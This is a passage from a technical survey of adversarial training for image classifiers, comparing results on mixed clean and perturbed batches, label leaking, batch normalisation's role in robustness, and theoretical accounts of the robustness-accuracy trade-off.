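| FGSM, using the correct label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
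| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The attack failed, since it raised accuracy by 12 points. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to FGSM differentiating the loss for the correct label, which makes the perturbation depend on that label. If the perturbations for "dog" and "cat" differ in a regular way, the network can learn to tell them apart and classify the image from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues say that an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the perturbed image correctly when the attack uses the true label, but wrongly when it does not.

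Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network showed the same pattern, but their PGD-trained one did not. Kurakin and colleagues likewise found no label leaking with many-step attacks, presumably because the perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. When they re-examined the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. These were too few to raise adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy at most budgets, which is why nobody had noticed the leaking.

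He, Li and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023). They gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label, ran FGSM as though that label were correct, and counted how often the network then predicted it. Chance would give 10%, and a working attack should give less. The figure exceeded 90% for a network trained with FGSM at 16/255 and was about 40% at 8/255. In another failed network, deleting a single channel of the first layer cut accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% but barely changed clean accuracy, so the network had relied mainly on that channel to recognise the perturbations. These networks had undergone what *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse to 0% accuracy under PGD during one-step training.

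Papers disagree somewhat about whether the effect requires the true label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in training that never used true labels to build the attack, and attributes it to the gradients instead. After one-step training, a small step in the direction that should raise the loss can slightly lower it, so the perturbed image becomes easier to classify. This is close to the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues describe, and both mechanisms could operate in the same network.

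Removing the true label from the attack was not enough to make the network robust. The Inception network whose accuracy fell to 1.5% had trained on steps towards the least likely class.

### Starting with clean images only

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on clean images alone for the first 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps before switching to mixed batches, and compared the results with mixed training from the first step. This is an abrupt form of a rising perturbation budget, with no intermediate stage that uses only small perturbations.

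After enough further training, clean accuracy differed by no more than 0.2 points. Longer delays lowered accuracy at large budgets by up to 4%. A 10,000-step delay had too little effect to matter, and the researchers adopted it so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. The test gave no sign that an easy start helps. But the 4% loss is hard to interpret, because accuracy under a one-step attack was a poor measure of this network's robustness.

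Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, repeated the idea with PGD. To save compute, they trained on clean images until the loss began to level off, then on fully perturbed batches made with 10-step PGD at 8/255. They had found that perturbations computed for a network early in its training hardly fooled the finished network, and concluded that the early attacks were wasted effort.

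Their CIFAR-10 results cover three residual networks. The last column comes from separate runs that stopped soon after the first learning-rate cut, once the clean test loss had settled.

| Network | Perturbed images | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, full run | Under PGD, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28x10 | From the start | 86.8% | 48.5% | 49.2% |
| | Delayed | 87.9% | 49.7% | 53.6% |
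| ResNet-50 | From the start | 75.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% |
| | Delayed | 74.4% | 41.1% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-18 | From the start | 73.8% | 37.0% | 40.6% |
| | Delayed | 72.8% | 40.4% | 41.1% |

The delay saved 36% to 47% of the training time in the full runs and reduced robustness little or not at all. It is less clear whether the delay improves robustness. For ResNet-18, its advantage shrinks from 3.4 points in the full run to 0.5 with early stopping, so most of it probably came from reduced robust overfitting. With early stopping, the advantage grows to 4.4 points for the wide network and becomes slightly negative for ResNet-50. The stopping rule also used test images and tracked clean loss rather than robust accuracy, so none of these comparisons is between the best robust checkpoints.

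The timing of the switch mattered more than the delay itself. When Gupta and colleagues switched after the learning rate had dropped, both clean and robust accuracy were worse because the updates had become too small for the network to adapt.

Something similar may explain the loss on ImageNet. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the Inception run lasted 187 epochs, and the learning rate shrank by 6% every two epochs. The learning rate would have fallen to about 70% of its initial value after a 10,000-step delay, and to roughly a fifth after a 40,000-step delay, which is about 50 epochs. Kurakin and colleagues did not vary the learning rate and the delay separately, so this explanation is a guess.

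## The share of clean images under PGD training, and the role of batch normalisation

Kurakin and colleagues varied the share of clean images only under one-step attacks. Two of the same researchers soon combined mixed batches with PGD, again on ImageNet.

### Mixed-batch PGD on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained Inception v3 on clean images together with their PGD-perturbed copies, weighted equally ($w = 0.5$), a method they called mixed-minibatch PGD. They say it worked better than training on perturbed images alone and helped keep clean accuracy high, but their tables don't include a network trained only on perturbed images. Training took about six days on 53 GPUs.

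At 16/255, the network classified 3.9% of images correctly under the most damaging of several attacks, each at most 10 steps long. This was little better than the 1.5% for Kurakin and colleagues' network, which was trained on one-step attacks. Kannan and colleagues then added a penalty on the difference between the network's class scores (logits) for an image and for its perturbed copy. With this penalty, called adversarial logit pairing, accuracy under attack rose to 27.9%, and clean accuracy was about 72%.

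The higher figure did not hold up. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the publicly released logit-pairing network with up to 1,000 PGD steps, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 already lowered accuracy significantly. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images and found that it was sometimes bumpier than in an ordinary network and lower close to the image. PGD needed more steps to increase the loss, but still succeeded.

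They also objected that a network trained partly on clean images is no longer minimising its worst-case loss, because the min-max problem has no clean term. Another objection was that Kannan and colleagues trained with targeted attacks, which push the image towards one chosen wrong class instead of simply raising the loss.

All the ImageNet accuracies here look better than they would under an untargeted attack, because the attacks were aimed at random classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, such as breeds of dog. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model mistakes one breed of terrier for another. An attack aimed at a random class might have to make the model classify the terrier as a teapot, which usually takes a larger change to the image. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because they considered confusion between similar breeds unimportant. That is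 reasonable, but robustness to random-class attacks is a weaker claim than robustness to untargeted ones.

### Removing the clean images in stages

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, compared training runs that kept all the perturbed images and differed only in how many of the clean originals stayed in the batch. They trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer residual network, on ImageNet for 110 epochs at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The training attack took 30 PGD steps of 1/255 towards a random class.

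The columns on the right give accuracy under random-class PGD attacks of increasing length.

| Clean originals kept | Clean share of batch | Clean accuracy | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 44% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 28.7% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 38% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 23.5% | 15.3% |
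| 40% | 29% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 40.2% | 33.6% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 34.6% | 32.1% |
| None | 0% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |

Against a 10-step attack, the network trained on half-clean batches has 3.7 points more robust accuracy than the one trained only on perturbed images. Its clean accuracy is also 15.7 points higher. Against a 2,000-step attack, however, its robust accuracy is 18.3 points lower, so anyone who tested with only 10 steps would choose the less robust network.

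This is partly because the short attacks can't reach far enough. The box around each image is 32/255 wide, and 20 steps of 1/255 cannot cross it. But 100 steps can, and the half-clean network still lost 14.7 points between 100 and 2,000 steps, while the fully perturbed one lost 2.5. The half-clean network was still losing accuracy between 500 and 2,000 steps, so its true accuracy under attack is probably below 20.9%.

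The slow decline suggests that mixed training not only reduced robustness at 16/255 but also made the loss harder to climb, a milder form of the gradient masking in one-step training. If a half-clean batch were simply equivalent to a fully perturbed batch at half the budget, a moderately long attack should be enough to reveal the lower robustness.

Robustness falls unevenly as the share of clean images rises. Accuracy under 2,000 PGD steps is lowest with 60% of the clean images, at 15.3%, and almost doubles when the share drops to 40%. These differences are far too large to be sampling error in the test, but they could be variation between training runs, which Xie and Yuille do not report. The difference between the two ends of the table is large enough to trust, but the middle rows are a poor guide for choosing an exact share.

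As more clean images are removed, clean accuracy also falls further for each point of robustness gained. Removing the first 60% of the clean images lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 points and raised accuracy under the longest attack by 8.2. Removing the rest lowered clean accuracy by another 11.6 points and raised accuracy under that attack by another 10.1.

Mixed training depended much more on the strength of its training attack. Xie and Yuille repeated the two extreme runs with shorter training attacks and tested them with 2,000 steps:

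| PGD steps in training | All clean images kept | No clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20.9% | 39.2% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 36.8% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 35.9% |

With 10 training steps, the mixed network still scored 56.6% under a 10-step attack, so testing with an attack of the same length as in training did not reveal the failure. The same sensitivity helps explain the logit-pairing results. When Xie and Yuille re-implemented logit pairing and varied its settings, increasing the training steps from 10 to 30 raised accuracy under the long attack by 19.7 points, to 23.0%. Other settings, such as the optimiser, had little effect. The penalty itself contributed little, since 23.0% is only 2.1 points above the plain mixture.

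### The explanation from batch statistics

Why should clean images do so much damage? Xie and Yuille blame batch normalisation. For each feature $z$, a batch normalisation layer computes

$$\hat z = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the batch mean and standard deviation, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ by gradient descent. At test time an image has no batch, so the layer uses running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training.

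Perturbations tend to make a network's internal features noisier. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, but mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on perturbed ones (these numbers are invented and exaggerated for clarity). A batch that is half clean and half perturbed has mean 0.5. Its variance is the average of the two variances, 2.5, plus 0.25 for the difference between the means, so its standard deviation is about 1.66.

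| | Mean before | Std. dev. before | Mean after | Std. dev. after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Perturbed images | 1 | 2 | +0.30 | 1.21 |

Batch normalisation should give the next layer an input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mixed batch as a whole has these values, but the clean and perturbed images separately do not. The next layer has to handle two kinds of input with the same weights, and Xie and Yuille argue that the network then fails to learn features that work for both. They call this the two-domain hypothesis because it treats clean and perturbed images as samples from different distributions.

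To test this, they gave each normalisation layer two copies, one for clean images and one for perturbed images, and shared all other weights. With all the clean images kept in training, clean accuracy through the clean copies was 79.3%, slightly above the 78.9% of an ordinary network. Through the perturbed copies, accuracy under a 2,000-step attack was 38.3%, almost as high as when training used no clean images, and it levelled off as the attack grew longer. It fell only to 31.2% when the training attack was cut to 5 steps, compared with 0.0% when both kinds of image shared the normalisation layers.

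A second test used group normalisation, which computes the mean and variance within each image over groups of features, so clean and perturbed images cannot affect each other's statistics. The network trained on mixed batches then had 67.5% accuracy on clean images and 39.0% under a 2,000-step PGD attack. Its clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher than that of the network trained only on perturbed images, with nearly the same robustness and in a single model. This is the paper's strongest evidence for mixed batches, but Xie and Yuille did not report group normalisation without clean images, so the extra clean accuracy could come from the normalisation layer instead of the mixture.

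Xie and Yuille also took the network trained only on perturbed images and retrained just its normalisation layers on clean images for a few epochs. This raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they instead retrained the normalisation layers of an ordinary network on perturbed images, its robust accuracy was 0%. Robustness therefore requires training the shared filters on perturbed images, but filters trained this way can also work for clean ones.

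Xie and Yuille note exceptions in which mixed training with ordinary batch normalisation still produced robust models. They say this happened on ImageNet at 8/255, and cite others who found the same on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. They suggest that smaller perturbations and simpler images bring the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together.

### Someone has to choose the branch

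With separate normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images, the network reached 79.3% clean accuracy using the clean layers and 38.3% robust accuracy using the perturbed layers. Clean accuracy was only 64.4% with the perturbed layers, so getting both of the higher figures requires deciding which set of layers to use for each test image.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with separate batch normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested both branches. The clean branch had 94.9% clean accuracy but only 0.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the perturbed branch had 82.8% and 46.2%. Choosing the right branch for each image requires knowing whether it is perturbed, which an attacker wouldn't reveal. An automatic detector would become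 part of the classifier, so the attacker could try to fool it too.

Blending the branches gives intermediate results at best. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) interpolated between them in a smaller ImageNet network at 8/255 in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*. The clean branch alone had 69.7% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy under an untargeted gradient attack. With 90% of the weight on the perturbed branch, clean accuracy was 57.1% and robust accuracy was 6.3%.

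*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) accepts the two-domain explanation but uses separate batch normalisation layers only in training. At test time, every image goes through the layers that processed perturbed images in training. This avoids having to choose layers for each image, but clean images then pass through layers fitted to perturbed ones.

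### AdvProp: keeping only the clean branch

The choice does not arise if the only goal is clean accuracy. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used separate normalisation layers for this purpose in AdvProp, the method described in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. For each clean batch, they create perturbed copies by attacking the network with an auxiliary set of normalisation layers in use. They then pass the clean images through the main normalisation layers and the perturbed copies through the auxiliary ones, add the two losses, and update the shared weights. After training they discard the auxiliary layers, which leaves an ordinary classifier that they do not claim is robust against PGD.

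The perturbations were small. Budgets ranged from 1/255 to 4/255, with one PGD step at the smallest budget and five at the largest. Xie and colleagues tried each budget on EfficientNets, a family of networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. These are the clean ImageNet accuracies for four of them:

| Training | B0 | B3 | B5 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 81.7% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
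| AdvProp at 1/255 | 77.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| AdvProp at 2/255 | 77.4% | 81.9% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| AdvProp at 3/255 | 77.3% | 81.9% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| AdvProp at 4/255 | 77.1% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

The smallest network did best at 1/255 and fell below ordinary training at 4/255. The largest, B7, did best at 4/255, and a further run at 6/255 reached 85.3%. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong perturbations. The differences between budgets for B7 are about as large as sampling error, so the trend across sizes is better evidence than any single column. An even larger network, B8, improved from 84.8% to 85.5%.

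The gains were larger on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify, B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

Separate layers mattered most for the weaker networks. At a budget of 4/255, mixed training with shared layers lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 3.2 points, whereas AdvProp raised it by 0.4. But for B7, mixed training with shared layers reached 85.1%, well above ordinary training and only 0.1 points below AdvProp. So mixed batches do not always reduce clean accuracy, even on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues think that the budgets of up to 16/255 and the older network used by Kurakin and colleagues both contributed to the loss that Kurakin's group found.

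They also tried training for 175 epochs on perturbed images only, then fine-tuning on clean ones. This schedule, roughly the reverse of a rising perturbation budget, raised B7's accuracy by 0.3 points over ordinary training but lowered B3's by 0.2. They suspect that the clean phase partly overwrites what the network learned from perturbed images.

### Are the statistics really to blame?

Separate normalisation layers give each branch its own mean and variance, and also its own learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. Under the two-domain hypothesis, the benefit comes from the separate statistics. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, separated the effect of the statistics from that of the scale and offset, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255. Robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training when the branches shared everything.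 When they shared statistics but had separate scales and offsets, it was over 34%, matching fully separate layers.

They then tried group normalisation and layer normalisation, neither of which uses batch statistics. Networks with either method still lost nearly all their robustness when clean and perturbed images shared every parameter, and recovered it when each kind of image had its own scales and offsets. If mixed batch statistics were the cause, these networks should not have lost robustness.

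Rebuffi and colleagues' clearest case is a vision transformer without batch normalisation. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, together with an extra learned vector called the classification token. They trained one with 86 million parameters on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and tested it with an untargeted 40-step attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
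|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 82.6% | 0% |
| Perturbed images only | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Mixed, all parameters shared | 82.4% | 0% |
| Mixed, separate tokens: clean token | 83.6% | 0.01% |
| Mixed, separate tokens: perturbed token | 77.7% | 49.9% |

Training on a mix of clean and PGD-perturbed images removed all the robustness from a network that doesn't use batch statistics, so corrupted batch statistics can't explain the loss in that network. Giving clean and perturbed images separate classification tokens, which added 768 parameters in total, restored most of the robustness.

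This contradicts Xie and Yuille, whose group-normalised network stayed robust. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the conflict to their use of a stronger, untargeted attack. That may be right, but the training differed too. Rebuffi and colleagues trained with a 2-step attack instead of a 30-step one, and Xie and Yuille had found that mixed training does not produce robustness when the training attack is short. However, two steps were enough for the transformer trained only on perturbed images, so the clean images still mattered. Training a transformer on mixed batches with a 30-step attack would help show how much the short attack contributed.

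With two classification tokens, as with two sets of normalisation layers, the user must choose which to use at test time. Rebuffi and colleagues avoid this choice by averaging the two tokens, which produces a single network at a chosen point between the clean and robust extremes. Equal weighting of the clean and adversarial losses was not the best choice, even with separate parameters. Raising the adversarial weight from 0.5 to 0.6 improved both clean accuracy, to 83.8% with the clean token, and robust accuracy, to 52.2% with the adversarial token.

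On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping separate batch-normalisation statistics for clean and perturbed images while sharing the scales and offsets. They trained ResNet-18 on equally weighted clean and perturbed images, using a 10-step attack. Robust accuracy here is measured under AutoAttack at the training budget.

| Statistics | Scales and offsets | Branch tested | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
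|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | Only one | 88.1% | 7.0% | 93.7% | 0.5% |
| Separate | Separate | Perturbed | 82.8% | 46.2% | 61.8% | 23.1% |
| Shared | Separate | Perturbed | 81.9% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 23.4% |
| Separate | Shared | Perturbed | 85.5% | 43.0% | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| Separate | Shared | Clean | 89.2% | 43.0% | 86.4% | 0.0% |

The first row casts doubt on the supposed exception for small datasets and budgets. Under 10-step PGD, the fully shared network scored 49.8% at 8/255 and 29.9% at 16/255, close to the networks with separate layers. AutoAttack reduced those figures to 7.0% and 0.5%. The clean accuracies were already suspicious, because the larger budget should have lowered clean accuracy more but lowered it less. Apparently the network had learned to defeat the training attack without gaining much robustness.

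Separate scales and offsets recovered almost all the robustness at both budgets. Separate statistics did nearly as well at 8/255 but less than half as well at 16/255, so the statistics matter, though less than Xie and Yuille thought. In the last row, a single branch has 89.2% clean and 43.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, with no need to choose between branches, but the effect vanishes at 16/255.

Zhang and colleagues also re-examined the direct evidence for two domains. Xie and Yuille had plotted the running means and variances of the two branches, which were far apart. But each layer's input has already passed through earlier layers with different scales and offsets, so the plots would differ even if the images were identical. A similar plot that Wang and colleagues published in support of the two-domain hypothesis has the same weakness, because it compares two separately trained networks. When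 Zhang and colleagues passed both kinds of image through the same scales and offsets, the statistics nearly coincided. In an ordinary network, random noise of 16/255 shifted the statistics about as much as an attack of that size, yet accuracy was 86.6% under noise and zero under attack.

Swapping the batch normalisation statistics did little harm either. At 16/255, Zhang and colleagues normalised the perturbed images with clean statistics during training, and the clean images with perturbed statistics. Robust accuracy was 22.4%, about the same as with matching statistics.

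The best evidence on the other side comes from removing normalisation layers. Wang and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-50 that standardises its weights instead of its features, weighting clean and adversarial images equally, on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 59.3% for the batch-normalised network, and only 2 points below ordinary training. Its robust accuracy under a faster version of AutoAttack was 9.4%, compared with 6.2% for the batch-normalised network.

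Those are large gains in clean accuracy, but robustness is low in both networks, and Rebuffi and colleagues say that it falls further under stronger attacks. The comparison also involves more than a change in batch statistics. In a smaller network, Wang and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with instance normalisation, which works within each image. This raised clean accuracy from 52.7% to 56.8%, while removing normalisation raised it to 70.1%. Most of the improvement from removing normalisation must therefore come from something other than the loss of batch statistics.

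Zhang and colleagues propose that the conflict arises because high accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack require different features. On their account, a fully shared network can learn to classify clean images well while only appearing to resist attack, and a few separate parameters anywhere in the network let it do both. Separate final layers also helped, though less. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, robust accuracy was 16.5% through the final layer for perturbed images.

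On this view, the network shouldn't need separate parameters if the training loss penalises faking. Zhang and colleagues kept the shared batch normalisation and added a penalty on the difference between the predicted probabilities for an image and its perturbed copy. TRADES, a widely used loss for adversarial training, has a similar term. At 16/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.9%. Both new figures are higher than those of the perturbed branch with separate layers, and the result is a single network. The penalty closely resembles logit pairing, which had added only 2.1 points on ImageNet, so the penalty's success on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger datasets.

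## A classification problem in which robustness costs accuracy

Clean accuracy and robustness can depend on different features of the same input. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) designed a small artificial problem and proved that no classifier for it can be both very accurate and robust, however much data it is trained on.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

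Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

The feature $x_1$ agrees with the label $y$ 95% of the time. Every other feature is noise with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. Let the number of these weak features be $d = 10{,}000$, and let $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it misses its mean by more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens 0.13% of the time.

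An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$, twice the size of a weak feature's mean, can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak feature. This changes its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the weak features of an attacked $+1$ example are indistinguishable from those of an unattacked $-1$ example. A classifier that averages the weak features misclassifies 99.87% of attacked inputs. The attacker can't change the sign of $x_1$, because a change of 0.06 only moves it from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ misclassifies 5% of inputs with or without the attack.

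Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do well on both clean and attacked inputs in this problem. A classifier with clean error $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\delta$, so 99% clean accuracy limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. The attack swaps the weak features of the two classes, so relying on those features helps a classifier on clean inputs but hurts it under attack. The bound comes from the data distribution, so a larger training set does not loosen it.

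Ordinary training also produces a classifier that relies on the fragile features. Tsipras and colleagues show that, with a slightly larger lean of $4/\sqrt{d}$, a standard linear classifier has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss instead gives the weak features no weight.

### Where a mixed objective switches

Suppose training minimises a mixture of the two error rates, $(1-w)E_{\text{clean}} + wE_{\text{adv}}$, where $w$ is the adversarial weight. The table compares three rules. The compromise rule follows $x_1$ unless the weak average has the opposite sign and a magnitude above 0.03.

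| Rule | Clean error | Error under attack | Mixed, w = 1% | Mixed, w = 5% | Mixed, w = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of weak features | 0.13% | 99.87% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 50.0% |
| Compromise | 2.5% | 52.5% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| $x_1$ alone | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Averaging works best at a weight of 1%, and $x_1$ works best at 50%. If those are the only two rules allowed, the switch comes at a weight of 4.9%. If every possible rule is allowed, it comes at exactly $1 - 0.95$, or 5%, based on the error terms in Tsipras and colleagues' proof. The compromise beats the other two rules only at weights between about 4.8% and 5%, and by less than 0.1 points.

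The best rule changes abruptly at a weight of 5%. At 4.9%, the best rule of any kind still errs on about 97% of attacked inputs. Above 5%, the best rule is $x_1$ alone, so raising the weight from 10% to 100% has no further effect. The mix of clean and attacked inputs determines which rule is best, but no rule does well on both.

Real networks are trained to minimise cross-entropy rather than the number of errors, and images presumably have features of every degree of reliability, so we have no reason to expect a sharp switch at 5%. Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks changed more gradually. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, training on half-clean batches gave clean accuracy 5.1 points higher and robust accuracy under PGD 4.4 points lower than training on fully perturbed batches.

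### Do image classes overlap?

The proof requires the classes to overlap. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so any values of the weak features could in principle come from either class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether image classes also overlap in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each training image, they found the nearest image in l-infinity distance with a different label. If the closest such pair is more than twice the budget apart, no two images from different classes can be perturbed into the same image.

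| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. The CIFAR-10 figure, 0.212, is 54/255, so any two training images from different classes differ by about 54 levels or more in at least one colour value. Even perturbing both images with a budget of 24/255 would not make them identical.

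Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfect classifier exists when the classes are separated. For each class, it measures the distance from the input to the nearest image that the class could contain, and it predicts the class with the smallest distance. A clean CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and, if the measured separation holds for the classes as a whole, at least 54 levels from every other class. A perturbation of 8 levels can raise the distance to its own class to at most 8 and lower the distance to any other class to no less than 46, so the prediction stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

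The weak point is inferring from a dataset that the underlying classes are separated, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. This inference is weaker than it looks, because data from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest pair with different labels would be roughly 4.4 apart, because at least one of so many noisy features nearly always differs a lot. The test requires only 0.12. The measurement therefore can't distinguish image data from a problem in which robustness provably conflicts with accuracy.

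Human vision is a better argument that a robust and accurate classifier exists, since people don't notice these perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems to show that a fully robust classifier may not be learnable from data, even when one exists and a learner can reach 100% clean accuracy.

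Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean and about 93% robust accuracy on its training images, but 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. The network could therefore fit clean and perturbed versions of the same images, but much of its robustness didn't carry over to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap for every robust training method they tried it with, but didn't always raise robust accuracy on test images. It raised one TRADES network's robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% with little change in clean accuracy. In the PGD-trained network, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve robustness.

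### Too little data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers a reason for this poor generalisation. Its model has two classes with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$ in $d$ dimensions. The entries of $\theta$ are around 1 in size, and each feature has noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$. Averaging $y_i x_i$ over $n$ training examples gives the weights of a linear classifier. One example is enough for 99% clean accuracy if the noise is not too large, because the errors in the many weights mostly cancel out.

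An attacker doesn't let them cancel. As in the three-pixel example, the worst perturbation lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and the errors in the weights add to that sum. Each weight has an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so while these errors dominate, the attacker can lower the score by about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The correct signal contributes about $d$. The classifier is robust only if the signal is larger, which requires

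$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \epsilon^2\sqrt{d} .$$

This is a rough derivation for one algorithm, but Schmidt and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reduce the requirement by more than a factor of order $\log d$. At a fixed budget, robustness requires about ten times as many examples when there are 100 times as many features, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on how the data is distributed. In a second model, every feature is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a robust classifier again needs only one example. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a layer that thresholds the pixels greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which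 has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists and every added training example has the correct label.

A small version of their example has inputs $(a, b, c)$ and the true rule $a + c$. The only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$, with target 1. Many linear rules fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest weights, $(0, 0, 1)$. If we add the example $(1, 1, 0)$, also with its correct target of 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The weight on $a$ is now closer to its true value of 1, but the weight on $b$ has moved away from its true value of 0.

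Whether this helps depends on the test data. If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 10 = 2.75$, so a correct example has nearly tripled the error. One more example in a new direction would determine all three weights and remove the error.

Perturbed images may have the same effect as $(1, 1, 0)$. They force the network to fit details around each training image, and with too few images it can do so at the expense of the broader pattern. Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra images and the robust model learns to match those labels. They prove that this removes the loss of clean accuracy in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried,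 with the largest gains on small sets.

### What each account predicts about more data

If Tsipras and colleagues' problem resembles image classification, extra data can't remove the loss of clean accuracy and might even reveal it. In their experiments, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when they used the full set. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) likewise argues that the gap between robust and ordinary models can grow with the amount of data.

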